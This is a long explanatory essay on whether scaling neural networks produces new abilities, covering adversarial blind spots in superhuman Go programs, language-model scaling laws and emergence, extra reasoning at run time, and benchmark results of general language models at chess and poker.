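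It makes sense that look-ahead would develop, because Leela's network learns to predict which moves a search will visit most, and calculating a few moves ahead helps with that. Look-ahead also takes several rounds of computation, which may be why depth mattered in Ruoss and colleagues' experiments. Among networks with equal numbers of parameters, those with two and four layers solved 55% and 41% of the puzzles, while those with eight or more solved about 80%. Training for one simple target can therefore produce an internal procedure that nobody programmed. Leela's look-ahead is better evidence of new behaviour than Kasparov's impressions of Deep Blue, but it is still limited to chess.

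### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, as AlphaZero does. The attacker used about 14% as much computation in training as KataGo had. It won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but human amateurs could beat it.

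The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. More search reduced the attacker's win rate from 97% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move to 72% when it examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

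Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. But KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. A superhuman rating therefore describes a program's results against its usual opponents and doesn't guarantee that the program understands the game's basic ideas. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

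Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The new version resisted the original attacker, but a retrained one beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- The researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but the last one won 42% of games at the same search setting, after using about a quarter as much training computation as the defender.
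- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer. The resulting program played at a professional level and lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81% of its games when the nine-round version of KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

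The transformer result suggests that the network design is probably not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spot, so it rarely has to defend a ring and may not learn how, however long it trains. But a lack of examples can't be the whole problem, because the defended versions practised on many ring positions and still failed when the shape changed slightly. Human players can easily learn the general idea and then defend against all the variations.

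## Experiments that enlarge language models

Each network in the board-game experiments learned one game. A language model learns from text on almost every subject, so enlarging one can show whether scale produces new abilities as well as better next-token prediction. Scale improves prediction so regularly that researchers can describe the effect with a formula.

### A formula for prediction error

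A scaling law for language models predicts the average error L of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens. The best-known version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest error any model could reach, because even an ideal predictor couldn't know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra error from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra error from limited training text. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure their errors and choose the five constants that fit best. If they enlarge the model but not the training text, only the second term shrinks, and the error levels off above E.

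In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for a language model's error, 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives it an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If a lab made both the model and the training text ten times larger, training would take 100 times as much computation, because it requires roughly 6 × N × D operations. The predicted error would fall to 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The part of the error above the floor of 1.69 would halve, and the typical probability of the correct token would rise from 14% to 16%.

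That improvement looks small for a hundredfold increase. But the formula doesn't show whether it comes from better spelling or better reasoning, which is the problem the murder mystery illustrated.

### How well the formula has held up

Jared Kaplan, then at OpenAI, and colleagues published influential scaling laws for language models in 2020. They advised labs to spend most of any extra computation on a bigger model, using 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text for ten times the computation. Hoffmann's team trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. The team's own model, Chinchilla, outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters, so labs had been building models that were too large for their training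 text.

Researchers have since criticized the rule of 20 also, partly because small choices affect the fit. In one reanalysis of Kaplan's approach, counting the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers raised the exponent α from 0.135 to 0.366. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three possible parameter counts for Hoffmann's models, which differ by up to 15%. The best ratio stayed close to 20 whichever count they used, and began to change with scale only when they introduced larger systematic errors, such as adding the same number of parameters to every model.

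Meta trained Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises error for a given amount of training computation, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users may train it for far longer than the rule recommends.

Extrapolation is less reliable. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.82. With their constants, the model in the example above would have an error of 1.89, and no amount of scale would bring it down to 1.81. Omitting the floor makes extrapolation even less reliable. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that doing so changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two for six models from Pythia, an open family of language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as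 a local empirical model because the slope can differ between ranges of experiments.

Theorists disagree about where the exponents come from. Liu and Gore argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) that α and β are both about 1/3 for current language models because of general features of the networks, such as the function that turns scores into probabilities. If so, the error above the floor falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of computation, and halving it takes 64 times as much computation. On this view, better data or a better design changes A and B but not the exponents.

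*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts the data exponent from two measurements of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context helps to predict the next one. The predictions closely match experiments on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. If Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues are right, a different kind of text could make the error fall faster with scale, whereas Liu and Gore would expect it only to shift the curve. Liu and Gore acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more testing.

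OpenAI recently published the errors that 13 models made in predicting its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Errors on this code aren't comparable with Chinchilla's, so they don't settle whether the laws still hold.

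Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that the prediction stage is still improving, but would like to see them plotted against training computation. OpenAI's chart uses dates, which are a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that even total training computation fell between those two models, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. The sudden drop in 2026 could therefore reflect more computation, better methods or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the test set is small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort the comparison.

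### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that some abilities don't change smoothly as models grow, the way prediction error does. They called an ability emergent if it appears only in larger models and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller ones. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most widely used definition.

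Arithmetic was one of Wei's examples. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, and the 175-billion-parameter version solved 80%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which models did no better than guessing until they reached tens of billions of parameters. Writing out intermediate steps also counted as an emergent ability under this definition, because it helped the largest models but barely helped smaller ones.

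In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model has to get all 20 steps of a task right. If it is equally accurate at every step, its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them, then its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
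| 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Accuracy per step rises by less than a fifth, from 0.80 to 0.95, while success on the task rises about thirtyfold. A small test can make the increase look even more abrupt. On a test of 50 questions, a model that succeeds 1.2% of the time will probably get none right and appear to lack the ability completely.

Schaeffer's team rescored the arithmetic answers by counting how many digits were wrong, and the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves. They found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

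One answer is that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about. A program with one wrong line may not run, so the difference between 1% and 36% matters to anyone who wants to use the model. On this view the jump is important, but someone who knew the number of steps and the trend in accuracy per step could in principle have predicted it. In practice, people usually know neither in advance. When OpenAI published its error figures, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of error.

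Other replies dispute that scoring explains everything. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved at many stages of training. Models with the same prediction error did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size. On MMLU and on school maths problems, performance stayed near chance until the error fell to about 2.2, then started to improve. The threshold remained when the researchers gave partial credit based on the probability a model assigned to the right answer, so all-or-nothing marking can't have produced it.

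New abilities that appear at a threshold in prediction error are somewhat easier to forecast, because the error itself is predictable. But a lab still has to find each threshold, and the relationship applies only to models that get similar training afterwards. Kaplan (2026) likewise says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction error can forecast a model's strength after the first stage of training, but leaves out what the model gains from practice with rewards.

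Chance can also produce a jump. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small networks many times, changing only the random numbers used in training. On some tasks the networks split into those that learned the task well and those that hardly learned it at all. Larger networks were more likely to learn it well. Suppose three runs in ten succeed at one size and seven in ten at the next. A lab that trains only one network at each size may see the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and conclude that the ability needs the larger model, although the chance of learning it has risen gradually.

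At least one abrupt change is visible in the training error. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that small transformers develop "induction heads" early in training. These are parts of the attention step that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. As these heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training error briefly fell faster. This happened as each model was trained, not as models were made larger, but it shows that steady training can produce a new internal procedure quite suddenly.

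Experiments therefore give some support to the claim that enlarging language models produces new behaviour, although many of the early examples were weaker than they looked. A sudden jump in test scores is poor evidence by itself. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers also use scores that can change gradually, repeat the training and examine the inside of the network.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

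In theory, writing out steps lets a transformer solve problems it can't solve in one pass. Researchers can measure the practical benefit by varying the length of the reasoning while keeping the parameters fixed.

In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made a model reason for longer before answering. The model, s1, had 32 billion parameters, and they had trained it further on only 1,000 worked examples. Whenever it was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait", so it continued and sometimes corrected a mistake. This raised its score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, which is two more correct answers on a 30-problem test. The improvement levelled off after "Wait" had been added about six times, and adding it more often tended to make the model repeat itself.

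Longer reasoning can even make models less accurate. In 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models simple counting questions with irrelevant details added, such as a probability. Some models made more mistakes as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use these details.

Another way to spend run-time computation is to let the model try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

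1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) tested an open model on real software bugs and found that the share it fixed rose from 16% with one attempt to 56% with 250.

Someone still has to identify the successful attempt. Software often comes with tests that do this automatically, but most questions don't. On mathematics problems, Brown's team found a correct answer among 10,000 attempts more than 95% of the time. But when they picked the most common answer, or the one a scoring model rated highest, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts. If 2% of attempts are right and 30% share the same mistake, for example, more attempts only make it more certain that the mistake will be the most common answer.

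Extra computation at run time can partly replace a larger model, much as search could partly replace training in Jones's Hex experiments. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model that used extra computation well could outperform one 14 times its size on mathematics problems that the small model already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra run-time computation did little, and using the computation for training worked better. Reasoning, like search, also requires extra computation every time the model is used.

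Larger gains have come from training models to reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The model's score on the AIME, a math competition, rose from 16% to 71%, and its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the rewards didn't depend on length. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised the score to 87%.

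Researchers disagree about how much new ability reward training adds. Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the originals solved at least as many problems. The training had apparently made good answers more likely but added few that the original models could not reach. That fits Pachocki's view that later methods mainly draw on what a model learned from prediction. Other researchers have reported new solutions after much longer training, so Yue's result may not apply to the reward training that labs use now.

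Mowshowitz attributes most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, to later training and reasoning, noting that the prediction error of OpenAI's models barely changed in that period. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that written reasoning doesn't lower a model's prediction error, so the error figures don't measure this kind of improvement.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates the size of the effect for models whose parameters are public. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power L, is another way of expressing prediction error. Among reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a broad index of capability rose about half as fast as for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived,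 followed by a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. Neither comparison holds everything else fixed, and reasoning models differ from earlier ones in training as well as how long they reason.

### Teaching a model with cellular automata

All these models learned from text that people wrote, so the intelligence in their answers could have come from the writers. *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether a model can learn a transferable skill from a source with no intelligence.

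The researchers used one-dimensional cellular automata from the family of 256 rules that includes Rule 110. For each selected rule, they generated rows of cells from random starting points and trained a separate network to predict later rows. Each network had the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but was not trained on any text. The researchers then froze its internal layers and trained only new input and output layers for each test task. If the frozen layers had learned something general, networks trained on more instructive rules should do better on these tasks.

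They measured each rule's complexity by how many different patterns its output contained, and compared this with the results.

| Test | What the researchers measured | Correlation with complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Squares that change colour in a fixed order | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.73 |
| Shapes that change colour, position and orientation | Speed of reaching 80% accuracy | 0.39 |
| Best moves in Nim, a game of removing objects from heaps | Speed of reaching 20% accuracy | 0.63 |
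| Next moves in chess games between strong players | Final accuracy | 0.44 |

A correlation of 0.73 means that complexity statistically accounts for about half of the variation between rules. For the harder shape puzzles and chess, it accounts for less than a fifth. More complexity also wasn't always better. Some chaotic rules, whose output looks close to random, produced networks that did poorly on the harder puzzles and chess. The best chess results came from rules that, like Rule 110, mix order and disorder.

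The networks also learned a more complicated method than they needed. An automaton's next row depends only on the current one, but networks trained on complex rules paid more attention to earlier rows. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this use of earlier rows is what transferred. In a follow-up, they shuffled the order of the rows in the training data, and the resulting networks learned the colour task much more slowly.

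The paper conjectures from these results that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". The effects are too small to support that. Final chess accuracy ranged only from about 18% to 20.5% across all the rules, and predicting a move is much easier than playing a good game. On the two shape tasks, nearly all the networks eventually reached almost perfect accuracy, so a complex rule helped them learn faster without helping them learn more. Complex rules also took more training data to learn, so some of the benefit may come from longer training rather than complexity itself.

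A larger experiment gives better evidence of transfer to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters first on 164 million tokens from automata on a 12 × 12 grid, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. A small random network supplied a new rule for each sequence, so the model had to work out the rule from the rows it had seen. This resembles how a language model picks up a pattern from a prompt more closely than learning a single fixed rule would.

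The early training typically lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%, or the error L by 0.04 to 0.06. Models that received it also reached the ordinary models' final error up to 1.6 times faster. Training first on the automata worked better than training first on ten times as many tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, which suggests that the models had learned how to find relevant information rather than learned facts.

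Gains on reasoning tests were uneven. With 32 attempts per question, the share of school maths problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. With four attempts, the score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. The improvement on one programming test wasn't statistically significant.

A network can therefore learn something from simple rules that is useful outside their domain. But Lee and colleagues' models still had to be trained on billions of tokens of human text afterwards, and they could not have learned what the words mean from an automaton.

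### Abilities that did not improve with size

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better answers on every test. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) tested OPT and Pythia models with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU stayed at 19% to 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, even though prediction error on those questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1. Accuracy at arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%, while accuracy at recognising paraphrased questions stayed around 60%.

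There may be a simpler explanation for these figures than Marín's conclusion that the models learned to give wrong answers confidently. If the error was measured on the letter of the correct option, a model that spread its guesses evenly over four letters would have an error of 1.39. Even the largest model had a higher error than that, so part of the fall from 3.1 to 2.1 may just be the models learning to answer with one of the letters. The below-chance scores are also less striking than they seem, because the margin of error with 250 questions is about five percentage points.

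A second experiment in the same paper swapped attention patterns between two OPT models, which greatly reduced their scores. But the models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before the swap, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of 20%. Marín also acknowledges that the drop may only show that models of different sizes are incompatible.

The scaling formula suggests another reason for the flat results. Within each family, the developers enlarged the model but kept the amount of training text roughly fixed, at about 180 billion tokens for OPT and 300 billion for Pythia. Enlarging the model alone shrinks only one of the formula's two reducible terms. Llama 3 8B is about a quarter of the size of the largest OPT model that Marín tested, but it was trained on more than 80 times as much text. It answers about two-thirds of all MMLU questions correctly, and GPT-4 reached 86% in 2023. These scores cover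 every subject, and mathematics is among the harder ones, but they show that models can score well above 20% on the test as a whole.

Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and warns that current ones are considerably more complex. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model has gained a particular skill because its average error has fallen. But they provide almost no evidence about the limits of today's models, which are trained on far more data, are also trained with rewards, and reason before answering.

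Language models have got worse at some tasks with size before getting better. In 2022 a public competition called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models did worse, often because they repeated a familiar phrase when the instructions asked for a changed version. Wei and colleagues then tested eleven of the tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters. Performance kept falling on only four of them. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest model, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

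## Observed results of general language models at chess

Companies build general language models mainly to answer questions, write code and do office work, so their strength at chess is a good test of whether general training improves skill at a task the developers weren't aiming for. Chess results are objective, and engines of every strength can serve as opponents. Most games also soon reach positions that nobody has played before, so a model can't get far by recalling old games.

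The rival explanation is that developers added chess data. Companies publish little about their training, but it could include recorded games as text for the model to predict, or chess positions as practice tasks with rewards, since a chess engine can grade the answers. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI disclosed in 2023 that GPT-4's training data included chess games, limited to players rated 1800 or higher. When a language model plays well, the cause could be general ability, practice at chess or both.

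### A text predictor that could play

In September 2023, users found that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continued a text instead of chatting, played decent chess when given the record of a game so far. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested it against Stockfish. *Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) cites the resulting rating estimate as around 1700, roughly that of a good club player, and notes that the model predicted the next move without any written reasoning. The model also made an illegal move in about one game in six.

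Newer models did worse. Acher found GPT-4 less reliable, and in 2024 the blogger Dynomight reported that the 2023 model easily beat Stockfish on a weak setting, while a range of other models lost nearly every game against it. GPT-4o played much better when Dynomight later made it repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own, which made the task more like continuing a game record.

This history fits an effect of training on game records better than a simple effect of size. Karvonen's Chess-GPT learned to play from game records with only 50 million parameters, so a much larger model with many game records in its training text could plausibly reach a rating of 1700 in the same way. Later training as a chat assistant may have made the skill harder to bring out without removing it.

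### Models that struggled against random moves

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 50 models in a setting closer to how people use them today. On each turn, the model can request the current board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It isn't given the earlier moves. It loses the game if it fails three times in a row to give a valid instruction, or if it hasn't moved after ten exchanges.

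In the first stage, each model played 30 games as Black against a program that chose its moves at random. Most models couldn't beat it consistently. Models trained to reason before answering won 45% of their games on average, and the others won 0.7%. Of the others' games, 72% ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, and most of the rest were draws. Only OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 games.

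The best models then played Dragon, a version of the engine Komodo that can be set to different strengths, each with an estimated Chess.com rating. o3 at low effort earned the highest rating, 758, compared with an average of 611 for the site's users. It scored 72% against a setting rated 750 and 3% against one rated 1375. The first score alone would suggest a rating above 900, so o3 must have done worse than expected against weaker settings, possibly because Kolasani and colleagues counted a game as lost if the model took too long to respond.

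The ratings also depend on how the researchers ask for a move. Against the random player, o4-mini at low effort scored 73% in the standard setting, counting draws as half. It scored 97% when the prompt already contained the board and the legal moves, and it only had to choose one. The ratings therefore measure both chess skill and the ability to work through a conversation without mistakes.

The comparison of effort levels is better evidence that general methods can improve chess play. At low reasoning effort, 11% of o4-mini's moves were blunders, meaning they cut its chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points, compared with 4% at medium effort. Only the amount of reasoning changed, so extra chess data can't explain the difference. Combining the suggestions of several copies of o4-mini made little difference.

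### Good at the rules, poor at judging positions

Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, tested which parts of chess the models had learned. They wrote 3,500 questions in five groups: the rules, common patterns such as pins and forks, short combinations, judging who is ahead, and choosing the comment that best explains a move. The best of 15 models, GPT-5 with reasoning turned on, answered 79% correctly. It got 97% of the questions on rules right but only 40% of those on judging who is ahead, where guessing among the five options would give 20%.

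GPT-5 scored 79% overall with reasoning and 44% without it. Across the six models tested both ways, reasoning added an average of 15 percentage points. When reasoning, GPT-5 used about 9,000 tokens per question, far more than a person would need to explain a chess puzzle.

Some of GPT-5's errors came from misreading the board, such as putting a knight on the wrong square or analysing a piece that wasn't there. The questions gave each position in a standard code, in which a letter stands for a piece and a digit for a run of empty squares. Neighbouring characters in this code may end up in the same token, which makes the squares harder to tell apart. Performance improved considerably when Wen and colleagues added a plain list of the pieces and their squares. In other cases GPT-5 analysed a position correctly and then gave a different move as its answer.

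These problems differ from the difficulty of tracking pieces through a long list of moves, because the model receives the current position. Chess engines don't have these problems, since an engine stores the board exactly and its code generates only legal moves.

### Ratings of the newest models

By October 2026, the best general models were playing much stronger chess. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings on the Lichess scale of 2201 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1822 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Each model, set to high reasoning effort, played four games against each of eight engines. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730, so Gemini's expected score against a grandmaster with that rating would be about 5%.

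Each model played only 32 games, so these figures are rough. The Elo formula implies a margin of error of up to about 175 points for models at this level, so the 130-point gap between Gemini and Sol could be due to chance. On the same scale, Stockfish was rated 2085 when it examined only 100 positions per move and 2597 when it examined 1,000. Sol played about as well as an engine doing very little search, even though its games often cost more than $15 each.

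Chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* includes even newer models. It estimates a rating of 1996 (interval 1895 to 2096) for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, based on 61 games, and 1867 (interval 1637 to 2098) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, based on only 11. Gemini 3 Pro, about ten months older than Astra, has an estimated rating of 1963, so the list doesn't clearly show that Astra plays better.

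Systems from OpenAI and Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, but the two companies' public models still play chess like strong amateurs. Progress in mathematics hasn't brought equal progress in chess. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since a system working on a famous problem may use far more computation than a model uses for a chess move.

### Why the ratings don't form one curve

The tests use different scales, as the results for the same or similar models show, so the figures of 758 in 2025 and about 2000 to 2200 in 2026 do not establish a trend. The data science company Kaggle estimated the 2025 figure of 1686 in the table, as Chessdom (2025) reported. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the two figures from matches among 11 models, on a scale that sets the weakest model's rating to 0.

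| Model | Rating | Scale | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 758 | Chess.com, estimated | One engine at several strengths |
| o3 | 1009 | Weakest model set to 0 | Ten other language models |
| o3 | 1686 | Human rating, estimated by Kaggle | Other language models |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | Weakest model set to 0 | Ten other language models |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1963 | Lichess classical, estimated | Anchored to engines |
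| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | Lichess, estimated | Eight engines |

The three ratings for o3 differ by more than 900 points, but the differences between models are more stable. Kaggle's 2025 estimates put o3 ahead of xAI's Grok 4 by 291 points, and the 2026 matches put it ahead by 236. This is expected in a rating system where only the differences between ratings have meaning.

The tests also differ in ways that converting between rating scales can't correct. Kolasani and colleagues let models ask for the legal moves but didn't show them the moves already played. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave models the position and the full record of the game, but no list of legal moves, and allowed three more attempts after an invalid move. Reasoning effort, time limits and the treatment of technical failures also vary. Language models have clearly become better at chess since 2024, when many lost to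 very weak opponents, but the published ratings can't show how fast they improved or how much each increase in training computation contributed.

### Strong at chess, weak at poker

In the Game Arena matches, which used models available in February 2026, each pair of models played 40 games. Gemini 3 Pro led with a rating of 1325, while Claude Opus 4.5, then one of Anthropic's leading models, was rated 236. A gap that size gives the stronger player an expected score of 99.8%.

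According to Stockfish's evaluations, the models were about level early in the game, then the stronger ones gradually pulled ahead. Weak models also tried more illegal moves as the game went on. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, whereas the Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2. The ranking hardly changed when games started from 20 common openings instead of letting the models choose their own, so Gemini's lead didn't depend on its choice of openings.

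The same researchers also had the models play two-player Texas hold'em poker, with each pair playing 20,000 hands. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each sequence of cards twice, with the players swapping seats. The table shows average winnings per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets).

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings per 100 hands |
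|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10 |

The model that played chess best lost money, while Claude Opus 4.5, one of the worst, made a profit. The rank correlation between the two games across these ten models is about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. If each model's strength in games came mainly from one general ability, the rankings should have been more alike.

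Folding too often may explain much of Gemini's poker result, however. When it had posted the big blind and its opponent raised, it folded 44% of the time, more than any other model, compared with 8% for GPT-5.2. Folding this often loses money in two-player poker. Gemini 3 Pro also came first in Werewolf, a game of discussion and deception, so its lead wasn't limited to chess.

Gemini's chess strength could still come partly from chess data. Google DeepMind has trained language models on board games in other research, so it has suitable data, but that doesn't show it used any of this data for Gemini. A clearer test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with chess data and one without, but no company has published such a comparison for a leading model.

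### Training language models on chess

Dionisopoulos and colleagues added chess training to a smaller general model, Qwen2.5, which had 7 billion parameters and initially played badly. They trained it further on chess examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good answers on chess tasks.

Some of their examples required only the best move, and others required a sequence of four to six good half-moves followed by the engine's judgement of the outcome. Both types worked well, especially when mixed with a small amount of other chess material. Simple questions about the board were less useful, as were written accounts of alpha-beta search, even though the accounts were accurate. The researchers suggest that these accounts contained too much repeated wording and too few informative moves.

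After reinforcement learning, the model chose better moves and made fewer false statements about the board. On several of the researchers' tests, it beat gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 17 times as many parameters. The version trained on single best moves often gave reasons that didn't match the move it chose. For example, it might analyse one move and then play a different good move it had hardly discussed. The version trained on sequences of moves played about equally well, and its reasons matched its moves much better.

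The final model still played poorly in full games against o3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect this was because most of its training positions came from the middle and end of the game. If so, the model had learned some of the tasks within chess without learning to play a whole game well. Going from those tasks to a whole game is a much smaller step than going from chess to other subjects.

### Memorisation or generalisation?

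Published results often rely on chess puzzles, which are quicker to test than full games. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) examined how much puzzle scores reveal. Tang trained KinGPT, a model with only 25 million parameters, solely to predict the best move in 13 million puzzle positions. None of these positions appeared in the test puzzles.

On puzzles with a forced checkmate in up to three moves, the best version of KinGPT chose correctly in 85% of positions. ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained on games, puzzles and chess writing, did so in 28%. (It is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT.) On a wider range of puzzles, KinGPT found the right first move 70% of the time, while C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained to explain its moves, found it about half the time. That comparison is less certain because the two models were not tested on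 exactly the same puzzles.

KinGPT had not seen the exact positions before, so it didn't simply memorise the answers. But its score shows that a model can solve many puzzles by learning patterns from a very large number of similar ones. A high puzzle score is therefore poor evidence that a model understands chess broadly, let alone that it can reason generally. When Bhaskar and colleagues tested C1-4B, its first move avoided a serious mistake in 43% of tactical puzzles, but it lost all 32 of its full games.

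Tang also trained a version of KinGPT on positions from games that Stockfish had played against weaker copies of itself. This version solved only 2% of the checkmate positions and often failed to produce a legal move. Training on ordinary positions may not transfer well to puzzles, but the poor result could also be due to the amount of data. This version had only about 55,000 training positions, less than half a per cent as many as the puzzle version.

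Similar experiments have also produced different results. ChessGPT's developers reported that its accuracy on checkmate puzzles rose from 27% to 71% when the prompt stated how many moves the checkmate would take. In Tang's test, the same kind of hint raised accuracy only from 28% to 31%. Tang suggests that such models may be unusually sensitive to the wording of the prompt or the difficulty of the puzzles.

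Tang recommends combining a general model with a program that checks its answers. RedPajama, a general model, found the right move in 1% of positions with one attempt, and in 21% with up to ten attempts and feedback after each mistake. However, the feedback included a list of legal moves, and the checker stopped as soon as the model found a correct one. Ten random guesses from 35 legal moves, only one of them correct, would succeed about 25% of the time. The checker clearly helped the model produce legal moves, but the result is little evidence that it helped the model reason about chess.

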